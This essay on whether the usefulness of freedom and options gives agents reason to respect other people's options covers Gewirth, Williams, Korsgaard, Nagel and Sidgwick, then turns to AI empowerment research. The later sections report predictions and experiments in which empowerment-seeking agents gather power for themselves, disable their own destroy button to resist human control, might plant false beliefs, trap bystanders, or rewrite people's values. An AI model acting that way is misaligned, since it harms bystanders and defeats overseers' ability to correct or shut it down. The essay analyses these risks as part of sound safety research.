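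Gauthier's constrained maximiser would keep this promise even after it no longer benefited from doing so. An agent that simply compared B with C each year would break it as soon as the benefit fell to 3, unless a court or other third party enforced it. Ben therefore needs to know which kind of agent Ann is, or to rely on a court that will remain stronger than she is. He also has to make the bargain while she still needs his glass, because after that he has nothing to withhold. Hume's creatures never had anything to withhold, so they could never have obtained such a promise.

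## Arguments from one's own freedom to everyone's

Some philosophers argue that Ann must respect Ben's freedom even if he can neither help nor harm her. They hold that anyone who values her own freedom is rationally committed to valuing everyone's, and would contradict herself if she claimed freedom for herself and denied it to others. If they are right, each agent's reason to protect its own options would also give it a reason to protect other agents' options, and the indexing objection would fail.

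### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

The most detailed argument of this kind is in Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth starts from a single action and asks what the agent has to accept if she is to make sense of what she is doing. In Ann's words, the steps are:

1. I am doing this for a purpose, which is to build a telescope.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I cannot achieve this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
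4. I must therefore claim rights to freedom and well-being.
5. I claim these rights simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that all agents have them.

Calling an action "good" here means only that the agent thinks it worth doing by his own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who would not set out to steal unless he thought stealing was good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through unforced and informed choice, which people can lose through violence, deception or addiction. Well-being has three levels. The most basic includes life, health and food. The second is keeping the abilities one already has, which theft and broken promises can reduce. The third includes whatever expands those abilities, such as education and wealth. These are much the same all-purpose means that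 appear in arguments for convergence.

Each step of Gewirth's argument is a judgement that Ann must make from her own point of view to avoid contradicting herself. He does not claim that she has a right because she has a need. Strictly, then, he concludes that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights, not that they actually have them. He thought this was enough, because nobody could have a better reason to do something than that logic requires her to accept that she ought to do it.

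The index changes when Ann claims a right, because a right is a claim on other people:

| | What Ann accepts | The same reasoning applied to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom as a necessary good | Ann has reason to protect Ann's freedom | Ben has reason to protect Ben's freedom |
| Freedom as a right | Ben has reason to respect Ann's freedom | Ann has reason to respect Ben's freedom |

In the first row, the two reasons stay separate however carefully Ann thinks. In the second, she ends up with a reason to respect Ben's freedom, which she could not have derived from the usefulness of freedom.

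Ann might try to avoid this by claiming her rights on narrower grounds, such as her skill as a glassmaker, which Ben may not share. Gewirth answers that she would then have to admit she would have no rights if she lost her skill. But she would need freedom and well-being just as much without it, and that need was her reason for claiming the rights. If she must therefore claim them as an agent, being an agent must be enough to have them.

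Gewirth's argument would entitle Ben to more than he could get from any bargain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth's rights include help for people who cannot secure freedom and well-being on their own, as long as the helper does not give up anything comparable. So if Ben needs his workshop to earn a living and cannot save it from a fire alone, Ann must help him if she easily can, which Gauthier's proviso did not require. But the rights cover only what agents generally need, so they do not oblige Ann to increase Ben's options just so that he has more. If he freely chooses to give up his furnace and enter a monastery, the rights give her no reason to stop him.

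### Needing freedom and claiming a right to it

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), accepts much of this. When people want to bring something about, they also want others not to get in their way, so agents have a general want for freedom. They also want an adequate range of wants, since someone could do everything she wanted by wanting very little. But Williams denies that agents must want as few limits as possible. People have to deliberate only because some things are out of their reach, and such limits are part of living a particular life. So even a successful argument from agency would support a reasonable amount of freedom for everyone, not the largest possible option set.

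Williams also accepts the last step, that if being an agent is enough to give Ann a right, it is enough to give Ben one. He thinks the argument goes wrong when Ann first claims her right.

Ann can reasonably say, "Let others not interfere with my freedom." She must then admit that Ben can say the same equally reasonably. But this means only that his demand is rational, not that it would be rational for her to comply. Similarly, a tennis player can see that her opponent should serve to her weak backhand, because that gives him the best chance of winning. She does not have to want him to, and she has no reason to make it easier for him.

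Williams argues that Ann can decline to make any rule about interference, so she doesn't permit others to interfere with her just by not forbidding it. Where there is a legal system, people may take whatever the law doesn't forbid as permitted, but where there is no law, the lack of a prohibition doesn't imply permission. He quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right to strike it down. Ann can likewise fight for her freedom without claiming that anyone who takes it wrongs her. Williams also asks why, if wanting something entitled Ann to make a rule, she couldn't make one that nobody may interfere with her telescope, since she wants freedom largely for the sake of projects like that.

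Alasdair MacIntyre made a related objection in *After Virtue* (1981). He argued that claiming a right makes sense only where people already have rules about rights, just as writing a cheque makes sense only where there are banks. Everyone needs freedom, but this need does not create such rules.

Deryck Beyleveld, who has defended Gewirth for decades, reconstructed Gewirth's argument step by step and tested the published criticisms against it (Beyleveld 1991). He later argued in *Williams' False Dilemma* that Williams attacked a weaker argument than Gewirth's. On this reading, Gewirth relies on a principle rather than on what Ann happens to want. The principle is that anyone pursuing an end ought to take the means it requires or give up the end, and someone who rejects it does not understand what it is to act. Since Ann needs freedom and well-being for any purpose, she *ought* to defend them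 unless she is willing to suffer the loss.

If Ann gives up astronomy, she no longer needs a telescope, but she will still need freedom for whatever she does instead. Her reason to defend her freedom therefore does not depend on which projects she has.

Beyleveld also argues that Ann cannot avoid taking a position on interference. She could hold that others must interfere, that they may, that they must not, or that no rule applies. Williams recommends the last position, which would leave her free not to oppose interference. But she has to oppose it, so she can only hold that others must not interfere.

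However, a person may have to oppose something while thinking that no rule forbids it. A goalkeeper ought to try to stop every shot, but she does not think that the other team ought not to shoot. Beyleveld could answer that the goalkeeper is free to leave the pitch, whereas Ann cannot stop needing freedom as long as she acts. But even if Ann cannot escape this reason, it may be a reason only for her.

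Beyleveld tries to close this gap with another argument. Ann must accept that, because she is an agent, her will has authority over what happens to her person. Ben is an agent too, so she must accept that his will has the same authority over his person. If she interferes with him against his will, she puts her will above his and denies the authority she has granted him.

In 1975, Colin Davies raised a difficulty for arguments of this kind. If an earthquake makes it impossible for Ben to defend his freedom, it is no longer true that he ought to defend it. Ann might think that her interference has the same effect. Beyleveld replies that an earthquake has no will, whereas Ann would be making Ben's authority over himself depend on what she wants. This difference is real, but whether it answers Ann depends on what "authority" means. If it means that Ben's will settles what *Ben* ought to do about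 his freedom, Ann can grant it and still interfere. If it means that his will also settles what *Ann* may do to him, granting it would give him a right, and she has not yet been given a reason to do that.

The argument works better for people who already accept that others' most basic needs count as much as their own. Beyleveld points out that these people must grant Ben the rights or contradict themselves, whether or not every agent has to share their starting point. Gewirth can then tell them which needs matter most. But he has not shown that an agent who cares only about its own options is making a mistake.

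### Korsgaard's regress of conditions

Korsgaard argues in a different way from a person's own choices to the value of everyone. In *Kant's Formula of Humanity* (1986), she argues for Kant's principle that we should always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" she means the capacity to set ends through rational choice.

Suppose Ann is grinding a mirror for her telescope, which she wants so that she can look at Saturn. A critic of options asks what each thing is *for*, and stops at looking at Saturn. Korsgaard asks what makes looking at Saturn good. She thinks it is good because it matters to Ann, not because of some value it would have if nobody cared about it. But people also have cravings they would rather be without, so Ann must not only want to look at Saturn but also have rationally chosen it as an end. According to Korsgaard,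 the power of rational choice does not depend on any further condition, so the regress stops there. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes her conclusion that "the unconditioned condition of the goodness of anything is rational nature". Korsgaard infers that rational nature must itself be unconditionally valuable, in Ben as much as in Ann.

Korsgaard uses a regress to argue that the capacity to choose is an end in itself, while critics of options use one to argue that final value lies in something other than options. The two arguments can be combined, because the critics' regress goes from means to the ends they serve, and Korsgaard's goes from ends to the person who chose them. Having the capacity to choose is also different from having options. A prisoner who decides to learn Italian is using the same capacity as the guard outside his cell, who has many more options.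 Korsgaard's argument gives final value to the people who choose, and anyone who wants to give it to their option sets as well needs a further argument.

In *Value without regress*, Timmermann (2006) denies that Kant argued this way. He reads the passage Korsgaard relies on as a survey of things that might be objective ends, with no regress in it. Korsgaard's argument could still be good even if Kant did not make it.

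Kant thought his principle ruled out coercion and deception, and also required people to adopt others' ends as their own to some extent. A Kantian therefore has reason to leave Ben his wood and sometimes to help him keep it. This goes further than a duty of non-interference, but it is a reason to preserve the options Ben needs for his ends, not to give him as many options as possible.

### Objections to the regress of conditions

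The argument begins from the idea that agents see their ends as objectively good, which *The Guise of the Objectively Good* (2013) denies. Williams has a similar doubt. He thinks calling something good implies that more than one person could recognise it as good, and people can pursue things without thinking this about them. Ann may regard her freedom as good *for her*, but it would be good without qualification only if it were good that she is a rational agent at all, and other people have no reason to agree that it is.

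Langton finds a gap at every later step too. Ann could think her ends are good without thinking that she made them good. She could think that her choices make things good without thinking the same of Ben's. And she could accept that both of them make things good without concluding that either of them is valuable, because what produces a good thing need not be good, as when manure produces fine roses or a war produces good poets.

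Langton concedes it would be hasty to reject the argument on these grounds. Allen Wood, for example, compares the power of choice to an authority. If we take someone's recommendations as authoritative, we must already respect the authority of the person who makes them. But the comparison works only if the person has authority before we listen to her, so Langton doubts it can help Korsgaard, who thinks choosing creates value.

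Donald Regan, who defends G. E. Moore's ethics in *How to Be a Moorean* (2003), makes a different objection in *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002). If nothing is good before someone chooses it, Ann has no better reason to look at Saturn than to count the tiles on her roof, so her choice will be arbitrary. It is hard to see why a power to make arbitrary choices would be so precious. If looking at Saturn is already worth choosing, her power of choice is valuable because it allows her to recognise and pursue such things. The regress then leads back to the things worth choosing, as critics of the final value of options said it would.

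Regan also doubts that people have the special worth that Kantians attribute to them. He says that he is not depressed and does not lack self-esteem, but cannot find in himself any deep worth that would explain why what happens to him matters. He still thinks that much of what goes on in his life is valuable. If this view of oneself is coherent, Ann can care about her own life without attributing to herself a value that she would then have to attribute to Ben.

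Korsgaard's view has changed since 1986. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), she recalls that she once took the argument to show that humanity has something like intrinsic value, but later decided that on Kant's view all value must be conferred. People would then have value because they confer it on themselves. Langton tests this idea against the case of Maria von Herbert, a young reader of Kant who wrote to him in 1791, in despair after a love affair ended. In a second letter, she told him that nothing attracted her any more and that she felt superfluous. Langton argues that if people are valuable only because they value themselves, Maria had lost her value. Langton thinks this conclusion is plainly wrong, and that Kant would have said Maria's worth did not depend on anyone valuing her, including Maria herself.

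The same problem arises for options. Suppose Ben becomes so depressed that he no longer cares about keeping either his furnace or his freedom. If the value of his choices comes from his valuing himself, Ann's reason to keep his options open disappears just when he may most need someone else to keep them open. If his value does not depend on his valuing himself, her reason remains, but it comes directly from the fact that Ben matters and has little to do with her attitude to her own freedom.

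A weaker version of Korsgaard's conclusion would not help Ben much either. In *Valuing humanity*, Stern and Watts (2019) draw on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard to argue that she goes too far in giving humanity absolute value, but they also think her argument needs this claim. If the argument showed only that Ann's power of choice matters to Ann, the value of that power would still be indexed to her.

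More recent work has not settled the dispute. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value* (2025) discusses an objection from Paul Guyer. If Ann ought to do something because she must do it to count as an agent, we can ask why she should care about being an agent. Korsgaard would have to answer that agency is objectively valuable, which is what she was trying to prove. The article modifies her account to try to avoid both this objection and Langton's.

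In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard extends the argument to animals. She argues that things can be good or bad only because they are good or bad *for* creatures, and that when we treat what is good for us as mattering, we do so partly as animals and not only as rational beings. Kahn (2023) replies that Korsgaard cannot rule out that we value our animal nature only as the animal nature of *rational* beings. An indexing objection to Korsgaard's original argument has the same form, since Ann could value the power of choice only as *her* power of choice.

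L. Nandi Theunissen gives another account in *The Value of Humanity* (2020). According to Kraut's review, Theunissen thinks that to be valuable is to be beneficial, and that people are valuable because they can benefit themselves by living good lives and help others do the same. This would give Ann reason to care about the options Ben needs for a good life, but it would not make those options finally valuable, because their value would depend on the life they make possible.

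### Whether reasons are public

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard admits that valuing one's own humanity may not commit one to valuing other people's. If reasons are private, meaning that each person's reasons have force only for that person, Ann can accept that Ben's humanity gives *him* reasons and still ignore them. Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons are public, meaning that people can share them, so Ben's reasons have some force for Ann from the start.

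Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be understood by only one person. If only I could judge whether I was using a word correctly, there would be no difference between using it correctly and seeming to. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, guide us in how to go on, so they cannot be private either. She adds that people who know a language cannot hear it as mere noise. If a stranger is tormenting me and I ask how he would like it if someone did that to him, he may carry on, but not just as he did before. He has understood me as someone with a reason for him to stop, and Korsgaard thinks that I have placed him under an obligation by asking.

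A critic can answer that a reason may be public in the sense that anyone can understand and check it, or in the stronger sense that it gives everyone a reason to act. Wittgenstein's argument supports publicity in the weaker sense, which an egoist can accept. Ann can know exactly why Ben wants his wood, explain it to others, and correct him if he has miscalculated how much he needs, without having any reason to leave it to him. The example of the tormentor is more persuasive, because most people do feel the force of such a question. But one can understand a demand without accepting it. A bank clerk cannot hear a robber's order as mere noise, but she hands over the money because he has a gun, not because she thinks his wanting it is a reason to give it to him.

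De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, agrees that the argument from public reasons fails. He finds that Korsgaard also argues, as Gewirth did, that being an agent is sufficient for having the value or right in question. He thinks this argument is more promising, but that her version also fails because of the way she develops it. This leaves open whether another Kantian could make the argument work.

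If reasons were public in Korsgaard's sense, Ben's reason to keep an option open would also be a reason for Ann to help keep it open, though she might have weightier reasons to do something else. This would apply to his plan to restore the church as well as to his basic freedom, but only to options that he has reason to want. If he has no reason to want a thirtieth brand of toothpaste, Ann would not get a reason from him to help make it available.

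### One person among others

Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) defended a similar conclusion by comparing other people with one's own future. Suppose a woman will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have reason to speak Italian. She has a reason to start learning it now, even if she feels no desire to. If she denied this, she would be counting only her present reasons, although she knows that the future is just as real. Nagel argued that someone who ignores other people's reasons makes a parallel mistake, because she fails to see herself as merely one person among others who are equally real.

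Nagel supported this with a claim about practical judgements. If Ann judges that she has reason to get out of a burning building, she accepts a justification for wanting to get out. She should be able to make the same judgement about a person she sees on a screen, without knowing whether she is that person. If "that person has reason to get out" gives her no justification for wanting the person to escape, it lacks part of the content of her judgement about herself. Nagel argued that she must treat the reason as agent-neutral to keep the whole content of the judgement when she takes this impersonal view.

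He later withdrew part of this. In 1970 he had claimed that agent-relative reasons are acceptable only if they derive from agent-neutral ones. In a postscript to the 1978 edition, he wrote that the argument shows at most that every agent-relative reason has a corresponding agent-neutral reason, and that the agent-relative reason may keep some force of its own. Ann's reason to save herself would then give Ben a reason to save her, but hers could be stronger.

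By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel had given up the idea that whenever one person has a reason to want something, everyone else has a reason to want that person to get it. A man may have a good reason to climb Kilimanjaro because he very much wants to, while nobody else has a reason to want him to reach the top. Nagel thought pain was different, since everyone has a reason to want it to stop, whoever is suffering it. He thought everyone also has a reason to want people to have liberty, general opportunities and the basic resources of life.

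This position fits many people's views about options. Ann may have no reason to care whether Ben restores the church, but she has a reason to want him to be free to try and to have the basic means to do so. Her reason to want Ben to have these opportunities can also be a reason to provide them, which goes beyond a duty not to interfere. However, Nagel no longer derives this from the mere fact that Ann has reasons of her own. He asks which things still seem to matter when we look at life impersonally. Someone who cares only about her own options may decline to look at life that way, or may do so and see nothing that moves her.

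Williams explains why Ann might consistently decline. When she asks whether strontium is a metal, it makes no difference that *she* is asking. "What should I think about this?" means the same as "What should anyone think, given this evidence?", so anyone who wants the truth already has reason to take an impartial view. But when she asks what to do, the action will be hers and will come from her desires. She can step back from those desires and examine them, but she still has them while she does so. Reflection alone does not give her an interest in everyone's getting what they want.

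Henry Sidgwick had reached a similar conclusion a century earlier in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), although he was a utilitarian and would have liked to prove the egoist wrong. He noticed the parallel with time that Nagel later used. An egoist who asks why she should give up a pleasure for someone else's sake may have to explain why she should give up a present pleasure for the sake of her own future. But Sidgwick thought the distinction between one person and another was real and fundamental, so an egoist can care equally about all parts of her own life and not at all about anyone else's.

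Sidgwick thinks we can argue with an egoist who says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because from that point of view her happiness matters no more than an equal amount of anyone else's. We can't argue this way if she says only that she ought to pursue her own happiness. The same is true of options. If she says "It is good that I have options", we can ask why other people's options are not good too, but that question doesn't arise if she says only "I have reason to want options for myself". The usefulness of options supports only the second statement, and an egoist who stops there has no reason to preserve other people's options or to leave them alone, unless doing so serves her own ends.

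A drawback of her position is that if someone locks her up, she can struggle and bargain, but she cannot claim that her wish to be free is in itself a reason for her captor to release her. Most people do think their wishes give others such reasons when others mistreat them, and this is much of the appeal of Nagel's and Korsgaard's arguments. Stirner's attitude to the tiger would be hard to maintain towards a jailer, though it would not be contradictory.

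## Making other people's options the goal

Neither bargaining nor argument guarantees that an agent will care about anyone's options but its own. Engineers could still build an agent that cares about other people's options by making those options its final goal. They would then choose the index themselves instead of trying to derive it from instrumental convergence. If Ann were such an agent, she would protect Ben's materials even if he were useless to her.

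### Cannell's argument for altruistic empowerment

Cannell makes this proposal in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He holds that at least one of four claims must be true:

1. Agents in realistic environments do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. A drive for approximate empowerment is not useful in an AGI.
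3. An AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. A selfish and an altruistic AGI differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

Cannell thinks the first three are hard to believe, which leaves the fourth. A selfish AGI would predict how the world might develop, find itself in each prediction, estimate its own power there, and choose the plan that gives it the most. An altruistic AGI would do the same with other people's power.

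Accepting the fourth claim means accepting the indexing objection. If the usefulness of power fits both designs equally well, it gives an agent no reason to be altruistic rather than selfish. Convergence still matters to the altruistic design because, in the earlier notation, Pⱼ helps to achieve Gⱼ. Someone who already wants to help agent *j* can therefore give it more power without finding out what its goals are. But the wish to help must come from another source, in this case the engineers.

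One reader asked why all four claims could not be false. The fourth does leave out some differences between selfish and altruistic agents. A selfish agent that wants power as a means decides for itself when to use it up, while an altruistic agent has to leave that decision to somebody else and may prefer that they never make it. The altruistic agent also has to consider many people, whose options conflict.

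Cannell finds it encouraging that the selfish and altruistic designs are so similar, because research on one will also help with the other. But when the difference is small, it is easy to get wrong, and the mistake is hard to notice afterwards. He accepts that an altruistic AGI would begin by gathering power for itself, since it could then do more for people. Neither its words nor its early actions would distinguish it from a selfish one. He hopes researchers could tell them apart by examining their internal workings or testing them in closed simulations.

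Byrnes doubts that engineers know how to give an AGI this goal. A person troubled by someone else's helplessness may help them, but may also avoid thinking about them or stop regarding them as someone who matters. All three responses remove the discomfort, and it is not clear how to make sure that an AGI learns to help.

### Assistants with one person to help

Exact empowerment is very hard to calculate in complex environments, so researchers use substitutes. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues simulated a person acting at random many times and measured the variance of the final states. Variance is easier to calculate, but it does not count options. It is 25 for someone who is equally likely to end up at either end of a ten-metre corridor, and nowhere else, but 10 for someone equally likely to stop at any of eleven points spaced a metre apart along it.

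Du and colleagues tested their method in *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft. They trained an artificial copilot on a mixture of the game's rewards and the player's estimated empowerment. With the right mixture, the copilot steadied the craft and helped players land, but when empowerment had too much weight, it overrode the player and hovered.

Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) measured another agent's options by counting the states it could reach. Their assistant learned to open a door for that agent without knowing what the agent wanted, but it blocked a tunnel when it planned only a few steps ahead. In a game of tag, assistants that tried to maximise their leader's choices protected it better than assistants that learned from direct supervision. Cannell suggests this is because the number of choices gives more frequent feedback.

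In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues used learned representations of states to apply the idea to more complex environments. They measured "effective empowerment", which is how much a person's actual behaviour affects the future, rather than how much it could. The robot that always takes the first of its eight doors has no effective empowerment, because it never varies its choice. An assistant with this goal might therefore count it as no loss if Rose, the New York communist, could no longer do the nine things she never does.

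Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested a robot in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot did not know her goal and treated every open cell as a place she might want to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

### Helping one person at another's cost

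Each of these assistants had one beneficiary, and anyone else present was an opponent. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In each of its grid worlds, an assistant tries to increase a user's empowerment while the bystander pursues her own goal. Both people earn a reward for reaching a star, in some grids after touching a key. They can stand on the star at the same time, so both can succeed.

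In one grid, the user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant learned to push a box to a spot where it trapped the bystander in a narrow hallway. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had moved aside. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and did so more often as training went on. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with three related measures, including Du's variance and Franzmeyer's count of reachable states.

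This assistant is altruistic towards the user, but treats the bystander the way a selfish agent would. If everyone had an assistant like this, the assistants could compete on their users' behalf just as Ann and Ben competed for themselves.

The researchers made 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the key and the stars, to check whether the harm depended on what people wanted. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not block it with the box. All 110 versions had the same walls and boxes, so we can infer little from this result about how often such harm would happen elsewhere. Yang and colleagues designed their grids by hand, and note that the harm requires a bottleneck.

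They then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 52 per cent of the 106 versions where the first assistant had done harm, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it had no significant effect on it. But the user earned significantly less than before. Someone who buys a robot to help a disabled relative might not accept that loss, even if the neighbours would.

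### Adding up people's power

An assistant that serves many people needs a rule for weighing one person's options against another's. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive such a rule largely from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu did for one person's options.

They start with each person's power. Let C be the probability that a person attains a particular goal if she pursues it, reduced somewhat for delay. Her power in bits is

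$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,2}$$

where the sum covers every goal *g* she might have. (The exponent could be any number above 1, but they think 2 is a natural choice.) If she can choose any one of *k* goals and be certain of attaining it, her power is log₂ *k*. This is counting again, because one of the axioms forbids giving some goals more weight than others.

Squaring the probabilities gives reliable options a higher score. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, scores log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

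The measure also allows for people's mistakes. Suppose a diner is nine times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any other single dish. With two dishes on the menu, she gets what she wants nine times out of ten, and her power is log₂(2 × 0.9²), or 0.70 bits. With eight dishes, she succeeds nine times out of sixteen and has 1.34 bits. With thirty, her success rate falls to nine in thirty-eight and her power to 0.75 bits. A robot that maximised her power would offer her about eight dishes, whereas one that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would offer as many as it could.

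For combining different people's power, the axioms require that it not matter who has it, and that a transfer from a stronger person to a weaker one be an improvement if it does not reverse their positions. They also imply that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another who started out equally powerful. Together with some more technical axioms, these lead to

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

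where *h* stands for each person in turn, and a higher ξ favours the weak more strongly. If ξ is 1, as in the 2025 paper, someone with *k* certain options adds 1/*k* to the sum. The sum therefore measures people's lack of power, and the minus sign makes a smaller sum better.

The table compares this with two simpler rules: counting everyone's options and adding up everyone's bits, as the second assistant in the hallway did.

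| Ann's options | Ben's options | Options in total | Bits in total | P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.64 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 4.58 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 4.32 | 1.15 |
| 30 | 1 | 31 | 4.91 | −0.05 |

The last row, where Ann has thirty options and Ben has no choice, ranks highest under both simpler rules and lowest under P. An agent that maximised P would also have a reason to put out a fire about to destroy one of Ben's five options, whereas the selfish Ann had no such reason.

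P protects people's last choices, but only up to a point. If Ann and Ben have two options each, the sum is 1. If Ben loses one of his, he alone adds 1 to the sum, so no number of extra options for Ann can bring it back down to 1. But if there is a third person with two options, the sum starts at 1.5. An agent could then reduce it to 1.4 by leaving Ben with one option and giving the other two people five each.

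Heitzig and Potham show that no gains to *k* other people can outweigh such a loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting each person against the combined gains of eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. The agent would then give almost no weight to anyone but the people with the fewest options. It would be willing to reduce more than 600,000 people from any number of options to three in order to give a third option to one person who has two. Heitzig and Potham accept that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. But a rule against taking anyone's last choice could protect those rights without distorting every other comparison.

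They also work out how a robot with this goal would behave in some simple situations. Suppose people get one in ten orders or confirmations wrong, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. The robot should then ask for confirmation once, which gives a person a score of 0.964 for attaining her goal, compared with 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot would also commit in advance to responding to commands in certain ways, because people can plan better if they know what it will do.

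Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. In the 2025 analysis, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would leave the destroy button working only if it thought people were very unlikely to press it. So even an agent whose only final goal is human power has reason to preserve itself, and may resist people when they most want to control it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if they could achieve more that way.

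Nobody has yet tested these predictions about groups. The grid world with the locked door contained only one person, and the 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

### Options that people cannot all use

The rules in the table treat Ann's options and Ben's as separate quantities, but people often cannot all use their options at once. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that the total amount of liberty in a society is constant, so laws can redistribute it but not increase it. He thought a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else prevents it, and that people prevent one another's actions by controlling the places and objects those actions require. If Ann fences off a field, Ben is no longer free to walk across it, but Ann gains the control he loses.

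If Steiner is right, an agent that tries to maximise everyone's total liberty has nothing to do. It would need a further rule about how to distribute liberty, and an argument for that rule that did not depend on increasing total liberty.

However, Steiner's claim does not carry over to options, because people can lack an option without anyone preventing them. Ann and Ben can both gain options by learning to read, and if lightning burns down the yard, both lose options and nobody gains control of anything. His claim is more plausible for control of a fixed stock of land or materials, which is where people's options conflict most.

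On Steiner's way of counting, the control a bystander loses when a robot assistant blocks a hallway may go to the robot rather than its user. If the robot counts as a member of the society, total liberty could still be constant, but the humans would have less of it. So even on Steiner's view, an AI that controls a great deal could increase human liberty by giving up some of that control.

Heitzig and Potham handle conflicts by asking how likely each person is to attain a goal given what others will probably do. Suppose Ann and Ben each want the last seat on a train half the time, and toss a coin if they both want it. When Ann wants the seat, there is a half chance that Ben doesn't, and if he does, she still has an even chance of getting it. She therefore gets the seat three out of four times that she wants it, and the same is true of Ben. If both always wanted it, each would get it only half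 the time. Their combined power therefore depends on how often their wishes clash, even if the train and the seat stay the same.

Heitzig and Potham's robot does not know what people want, so it averages over all the goals they might have. This could badly overestimate people's power if most of them want the same few things. For example, if the robot treats a typical person as equally likely to want a house in the desert or by the sea, a thousand people may each seem likely to get a house by the sea, even if most of them want one and there are too few.

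### Which beings count

Cannell considers whether an altruistic AGI would also empower animals, aliens, the dead or the earth as a whole, and answers "maybe yes". The answer would depend on how broadly the system recognises agents, and he thinks a broad conception is more likely to last. He suggests that agents are systems that maintain their potential for power over the future.

By this standard, companies and armies are agents, and so is the AGI itself. An AGI that counted itself among its beneficiaries could take power from people and still increase the total. Cannell also points out that one can calculate empowerment for any output channel, even one that no agent controls. We could calculate it for a garden sprinkler, so we can't use the formula to decide which beings deserve empowerment.

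Even if only humans count, the agent has to know which ones. Cannell thinks an AGI that aimed to empower a particular group of people might try to end reproduction, and that one with a broader target would be less likely to. But if the agent uses P, a broad target causes another problem: anyone whose power is limited adds something to the sum, so every birth makes P worse. If Ann and Ben have five options each and a third person with five options joins them, P falls from 1.32 to 0.74, though nobody has lost any options.

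Deaths raise a similar problem. If the agent drops dead people from the sum, it can improve P by killing someone. If it keeps them on the list as people with no power, killing someone is one of the worst things it can do. Heitzig and Potham avoid this choice by fixing the list of people in advance. They expect larger applications to raise questions about population and who counts as human, as theories of welfare do.

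### People whose desires change

The agent also has to recognise the same beneficiary over time. Byrnes imagines an AGI that spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to someone on Tuesday. He compares it with one that spends Monday brainwashing the person into wanting power, so that from Tuesday she is better at gathering resources herself. The first seems good and the second terrible, but he does not see how a formula for empowerment would distinguish them. Cannell replies that an AGI more capable than humans would do better to create the wealth itself than to turn a person into someone who could.

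This reply may be right about wealth, but it makes the person's safety depend on brainwashing being inefficient. Charlie Steiner, a writer on AI alignment, objects to the goal itself. He compares changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, while others join rivers that all flow to the same ocean, where no trace of their source remains. An AGI that wanted him to be powerful would not care what he wanted the power for, and would like to persuade or rewrite him to want power for its own sake. It would do the same to a sadist or a paperclip maximiser, so all three would end up alike.

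Cannell answers that an agent can empower someone only if it can identify the same person in the future, so it must preserve her identity. He adds that the agent would have no reason to change her long-term goals, though it might make her more patient. Steiner replies that the agent, in its search for power, would treat identity as a constraint to work around. It would look for whatever future being had the most control and still passed the test for being the same person.

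This depends on what the test requires. Suppose an AI persuades Ben to forget about the church and devote himself to accumulating building materials. If the test requires only the same body and memories, he passes, and he is now more powerful. If it requires the same desires, he fails, but so would anyone who changed their mind after a conversation with a friend. We could allow only the changes that Ben would approve of beforehand, but to apply that rule, the AI must know what Ben cares about, not just how many things he can do.

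Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power covers all the goals she might have and gives no special weight to her actual goal. Replacing one of her goals with another would therefore leave her power unchanged. This removes one incentive to make people power-hungry, but it also gives the robot no direct reason to avoid changing what they want.

### Options that nobody gets to use

Making other people's options the goal still leaves the question of what the options are for. Byrnes asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to "empower" a pet turtle as much as possible, and says he has no idea. He argues from this example that an AGI may not have a robust concept of empowerment, because it would learn from everyday examples of humans helping humans, which may give little guidance in unfamiliar cases. He suggests that people work out a formula for empowerment themselves and teach it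 to the AGI directly.

A formula for counting options would favour giving the turtle a motorised tank over a pond, because the turtle could steer the tank around the world and reach far more states. Most of us would choose the pond, because we judge what to do for a turtle by what turtles need and seem to enjoy. With humans, we often have a rough idea of which options matter, so we may not notice that we are relying on it.

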